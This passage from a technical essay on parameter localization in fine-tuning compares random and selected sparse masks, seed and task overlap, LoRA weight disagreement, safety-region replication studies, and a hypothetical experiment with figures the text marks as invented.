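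| Model | About 1,300 trainable parameters | About 13,000 | About 130,000 | About 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | −5.3 | −1.8 | −0.3 | not listed |
| OPT-1.3b | not tested | −3.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| OPT-13b | not tested | not tested | −0.7 | +0.2 |

With about 130,000 random parameters, all three models came within a point of full fine-tuning, although this was 0.1 percent of the smallest model and 0.001 percent of the largest. With fewer parameters, random masks do worse than full fine-tuning, and a better selection might close the gap. Panigrahi and colleagues' grafting regions contain only a few thousand parameters, but their values were copied from an already fine-tuned model, not learned by training those parameters alone.

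The number of parameters required also depends on how much information the training data contains. Xu and Zhang trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, using 1,000 examples in one case and the full training set in another. With 1,000 examples, a random mask with a density of 0.01 percent scored 68.8 and full fine-tuning scored 67.6. With the full set, the mask scored 74.5 and full fine-tuning 81.2. Raising the mask's density to 0.1 percent brought its score to 80.1, so most of the shortfall came from training too few parameters. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward may need fewer parameters, because that reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, whereas a supervised example specifies every word.

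How the parameters are chosen matters most when the model starts far from a solution. When Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, choosing a new random 0.5 percent of the parameters after each pass through the data gave an accuracy of 74.8 percent. Choosing them by Fisher information gave 90.5 percent, and training all the parameters gave 93.9 percent. The learning rate is less likely to explain this gap, since they ran a new search over five rates for this experiment. When they trained 10 percent of the parameters, the gap between random and Fisher selection shrank to about four points. When Xu and Zhang fine-tuned a pretrained image model on the same dataset, training a fixed random 0.1 percent of the parameters gave 98.3 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for full fine-tuning.

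## What overlap can say about whether a task is localized

Random masks often train about as well as selected ones when they contain enough parameters. Even so, the overlap between seeds, whether low or high, is not enough evidence to conclude whether tasks are localized.

### The argument from low overlap

Prasanna and colleagues stated the argument from low overlap in their study of pruning BERT, which used five seeds for the output layer. They reasoned that if the surviving attention heads and feed-forward blocks did well because they encoded linguistic knowledge, roughly the same ones should survive in every run. But Fleiss' kappa for the surviving heads was only 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. (Kappa corrects agreement for chance, and for masks it equals Nogueira and colleagues' Φ.) They concluded that survival depended more on the output layer's random starting values than on how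 useful particular pretrained weights were. At any stage of pruning, most heads had similarly low importance scores, so it made little difference which one was removed.

Of the four meanings of localization, low overlap counts most strongly against uniqueness. If two runs learn a task equally well but share only a tenth of the parameters they train, neither run's set is the only one that works. Low overlap also counts against one form of necessity. The second run left nine tenths of the first run's set at their pretrained values, so those parameters did not have to change for the model to learn the task, although the first run's finished model may still depend on them.

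Finding different parameter sets with different seeds doesn't refute the claim that changing one set is enough to learn the task, because each set was enough in its own run. Each set could also still be specific to that task.

Low overlap does not rule out a unique core, because even if runs share only a tenth of their parameters, that tenth might account for most of the performance. Prasanna and colleagues tested the components that survived pruning under all five seeds. For most tasks, these contained only about 10 to 26 percent of the model's weights, but performance fell by only about 10 points on average. In the study of facts in GPT-2, by contrast, removing the weights common to three seeds had little effect. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training or removing only the shared parameters, but not by measuring overlap.

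### Different weights can make the same change

A defender of localization can argue that comparing masks misses the agreement that matters, because different weights may make the same change to what a model computes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives an example from steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activity. It built the vectors from circuits, then rebuilt both using a new sample of examples. The circuits' connections agreed only moderately, with a Jaccard index of 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, because each was an average over many features and depended little on any one connection.

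In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between weights and function. They adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text, to predict brain activity in people watching television episodes and films. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and compared all 105 pairs of runs from 15 seeds.

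| What they compared | Mean agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | 0.026 |
| Change in a single module's output | 0.151 |
| Change in the model's features after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Change in the features after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change in the features at the layer used for prediction | 0.860 |
| Change in the predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

The last figure is a correlation and the others are cosine similarities. The updates to the weights were nearly orthogonal, yet their effects on the predictions largely coincided. The seeds' components were also nearly interchangeable. When Ying and colleagues paired one seed's adapted model with another seed's final prediction layer, the score fell by only 0.0012, from about 0.320.

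LoRA's design causes much of the disagreement between the weights. LoRA writes the update to a weight matrix as a product,

ΔW = BA

where A has only 16 rows in this study. A starts with random values and changes little during training, so every row of ΔW is a mixture of nearly the same 16 random rows. Suppose a matrix has 2,000 inputs and the ideal update is exactly the same for two seeds. If A stays fixed, each run can make only the part of that update that lies in its own 16 random directions. The expected cosine similarity between the two parts is about 16/2,000, or 0.008. The updates would look unrelated even though the ideal change was identical.

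Sparse fine-tuning has no such matrix, so if two of its masks differ, the difference comes from the selection rule and can't be due to a random restriction on the updates. LoRA also changes nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts, so masks of the changed weights would overlap almost completely across the 15 seeds, despite the cosine similarity of 0.026. The brain-encoding study offers an analogy for sparse masks but no evidence about how they behave.

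To show that the reply holds for masks, researchers would have to compare the models' predictions, because models with equal accuracy can solve a task in different ways. Juneja and colleagues' runs differed only in seed, but some relied on shared words and others on syntax. Circuits that differ in structure can also differ in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extracted circuits while varying choices such as the size threshold and the sample of prompts. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but they were functionally uncorrelated, with a kappa of 0.015.

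### If many sets work, does any one of them matter?

This defense of localization relies on the idea that many sets of parameters may do the same job, which weakens the claim about each set. If training succeeds with 95 of 100 random masks, its success with the selected mask is almost no evidence that the selected parameters are special.

Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) make this objection with an experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked out the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Editing these heads made the model more truthful, while editing random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect.

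Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and the selected heads lost their advantage. Editing 16 random heads was often as effective as editing the selected 16, and both were about as effective as adapting all the heads. Of 24 heads they tested individually, five could each match this result. At that rate, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads could match it, although 24 is a small sample. The selected heads had seemed special because the original edits worked poorly on other heads. A low learning rate can put random masks at a similar disadvantage.

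They conclude that a location no better than a random one does not count as localization in any useful sense. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) likewise points out that a successful edit does not show that its location is necessary or the best one to edit.

How much this objection matters depends on how rare working sets are. Nearly all of Adewuyi and colleagues' random masks worked at a density of 1 percent, so we learn little about any particular mask from the fact that it works. Panigrahi and colleagues found that random grafting regions performed far worse than learned ones at much lower densities. A working region of 8,500 parameters is therefore uncommon in their models, though it need not be unique.

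### Whether a localization has to replicate

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied "safety regions", sets of parameters that supposedly control whether a model refuses harmful requests. They argue that such a region should be a property of the model, so a method should find the same region whichever safety dataset it uses. They ran published methods on ten datasets and divided the number of parameters found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one. The result was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, while identical regions would give 1.

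One method scored 0.29 on this strict test, with regions that each contained 1 percent of the parameters. Ten random sets of that size would almost certainly have no parameter common to all of them. The result is evidence against a region with a fixed boundary, but it is compatible with a substantial shared core.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that should come with a measure of uncertainty. They propose repeating the analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. Their own circuits averaged 0.56 under this kind of resampling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into potentially interpretable features. Often fewer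 than half of these features recur when the seed changes.

The same literature gives reasons not to reject a localization just because it fails to replicate. Méloux and colleagues stress that unstable circuits do not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because small samples and approximate scores can also cause instability. They add that a measure that weights important connections more heavily might reveal a stable core. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over when someone freezes a safety region. They present their results as a diagnosis of current methods, not as a refutation of the methods' practical successes.

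Replication can also fail at one level of description and succeed at another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that autoencoder features that do not recur individually still together span a subspace that recurs. *Position* (2026) argues that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level where they stay the same across settings. It cites evidence that the attention heads most responsible for telling word senses apart are in different layers depending on the seed. By that argument, a theory of this ability would have to describe what the heads do rather than which layer they are in.

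Whether replication is necessary depends on the claim. If returning 8,500 parameters to their pretrained values removes a skill from one fine-tuned model, that result holds for that model regardless of what another seed would have produced. If the claim is that these are *the* parameters for the skill, rather than *a* set that works, repeated searches of the same model should also agree. A claim about where BERT generally learns to classify reviews and a plan to protect the same parameters in future models both require agreement between training runs.

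### The argument from high overlap

High overlap between seeds is not always evidence that a task is localized, because a method may select the same parameters for every task, as it does when it selects the largest pretrained weights. A selection rule can also raise overlap by leaving out the components on which seeds would disagree. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 across 40 seeds for circuits in an image classifier. Its method includes a component only when the estimated probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold, and leaves borderline cases undecided. This makes the circuits reproducible by design, so the high agreement does not by itself show that the classifier uses separate components for each class.

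The safety-region study shows why comparisons with other tasks matter. Li, Su and colleagues removed parameters that also scored highly on harmless requests, then remeasured the overlap among the ten safety regions. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18 with one method and from 0.62 to 0.16 with another. So the parameters common to all ten regions were disproportionately ones the model also used for ordinary requests.

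Shared randomness can raise overlap too. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* found that pruning masks from the same starting weights overlapped no more than expected by chance. When part of the remaining randomness was also fixed, overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. Fixing the seed can therefore make two tasks appear to depend on the same parameters.

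Two models with identical masks may not have learned the same thing. Panigrahi and colleagues copied fine-tuned values into the region they found for QNLI, and separately trained only that region from its pretrained values. The retrained model scored higher on QNLI, at 87.4 percent compared with 84.7 for the grafted model. But on a two-label version of SNLI, which was new to both models, it scored only 66.4 percent, compared with 80.1 for the grafted model. The mask alone therefore did not determine how well the skill carried over to new data.

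### Reading the two overlaps together

The table combines overlap between seeds on one task with overlap between tasks. "High" means clearly above a baseline that matches the structure of the masks, and "low" means close to that baseline.

| | Low overlap between tasks | High overlap between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap between seeds** | The task affects the selection in a repeatable way. This supports a task-specific selection, but other sets might work equally well. | The base model or selection rule may favour the same parameters for every task, or the tasks may share a skill. This does not support a separate place for each task. |
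| **Low overlap between seeds** | The selection varies mostly by chance. This counts against a unique set, but does not show that the tasks need different parameters. | Independent runs with equally large sets should not produce this result. Shared seeds, unequal set sizes or too few runs are likely causes. |

The bottom-right cell should be empty because, by the earlier formula for selection probabilities, the expected overlap between two tasks can't exceed the average of their two seed controls.

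The size of the gap between the two overlaps also matters. Both can exceed chance and still differ enough to show that the task affects which parameters are selected, as with film reviews and finding names in the earlier invented example.

Reinforcement learning seems closest to the top-right cell, because Zhu and colleagues' models trained on different data overlapped almost as much as the two Tulu seeds, although the base models differed. The language masks of lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning (LT-SFT) belong in the left column, because most pairs of languages overlap little, but we can't tell which row they belong in without a seed control. The grafting regions for different tasks are hard to place for the same reason.

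### A study that could decide a case

Testing whether a task is localized would require running several seeds for each of several tasks, then experimenting on the selected parameters. Suppose researchers apply LT-SFT to BERT-base on film reviews, sentence inference and finding names, with five seeds per task. Every run uses the same number of examples and training steps, and a density of 0.5 percent. The 15 masks give 30 pairs from the same task and 75 from different tasks.

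Comparisons of performance, like comparisons of overlap, need parameter sets of equal size. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) took pruned networks found for one task and trained them on others. It first pruned every network by 70 percent, since a larger network might do well simply because of its size. Networks from only three of the eleven source tasks transferred to more than two other tasks.

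Next, the researchers shuffle the masks within each row and within narrow bands of pretrained weight size to get a matched baseline. Suppose this baseline is 5 percent and the observed overlaps are the same as in the earlier invented example.

| Runs compared | Overlap (invented) | Corrected for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different seeds | 30% | 0.26 |
| Film reviews and sentence inference | 28% | 0.24 |
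| Film reviews and finding names | 6% | 0.01 |

With the matched baseline, the overlap between the film-review and name-finding tasks almost disappears. But these figures do not show whether the selected parameters matter for learning.

To find out, the researchers train the model on film reviews using masks from other seeds, masks from other tasks and matched random masks. They tune the learning rate separately for each kind of mask. Each run uses a new seed, so that no mask benefits from the output layer that helped select it.

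They also reset the selected parameters to their pretrained values. This test requires a fully fine-tuned model, such as the one from LT-SFT's first phase, because resetting every selected parameter in the final sparse model would restore the pretrained network beneath the output layer. LT-SFT selects the parameters that moved furthest, so a fair comparison resets enough other parameters to match the total size of the selected changes. Finally, the researchers freeze the selected set and train everything else.

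The accuracies below are also invented. Both cases are compatible with the same overlaps, and full fine-tuning scores 92 percent in both.

| Test on film reviews | Accuracy in case A (invented) | Accuracy in case B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Train the run's own mask | 92% | 92% |
| Train a film-review mask from another seed | 92% | 92% |
| Train a sentence-inference mask | 92% | 91% |
| Train a name-finding mask | 92% | 84% |
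| Train a matched random mask | 92% | 83% |
| Remove the selected changes after full fine-tuning | 70% | 70% |
| Remove equally large changes elsewhere | 89% | 89% |
| Freeze the selected set and train everything else | 92% | 85% |

In case A, removing the selected changes lowers the fully fine-tuned model's performance by 22 points, so that model depends on them. The selected set is also enough for the task, but it is neither unique nor necessary for learning, because the model can learn the task just as well with any of the other masks or with the selected set frozen.

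In case B, random and name-finding masks do much worse, and freezing the selected set limits what the model can learn. The selected set therefore contains parameters that are hard to replace. Masks from other film-review seeds share only 30 percent of their parameters with the selected set but still work, so the shared parameters may be the important ones. Training only the shared parameters would test this.

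Even case B would not show that the set is specific to film reviews, because the inference masks work almost as well. The researchers would also need to train a model on the name-finding task using the film-review masks. If those masks worked as well as the ones chosen for name-finding, they would be good general-purpose masks rather than the location of one skill.

In case A, equal accuracy would not show that the runs had learned the same thing. Comparing how each run changes the model's predictions, as Ying and colleagues did, would help test this, especially on data from outside the training task. Any differences in accuracy also have to be larger than the normal variation between seeds. One run per mask could not reliably distinguish case A from case B on a task as variable as RTE was for Dodge and colleagues.
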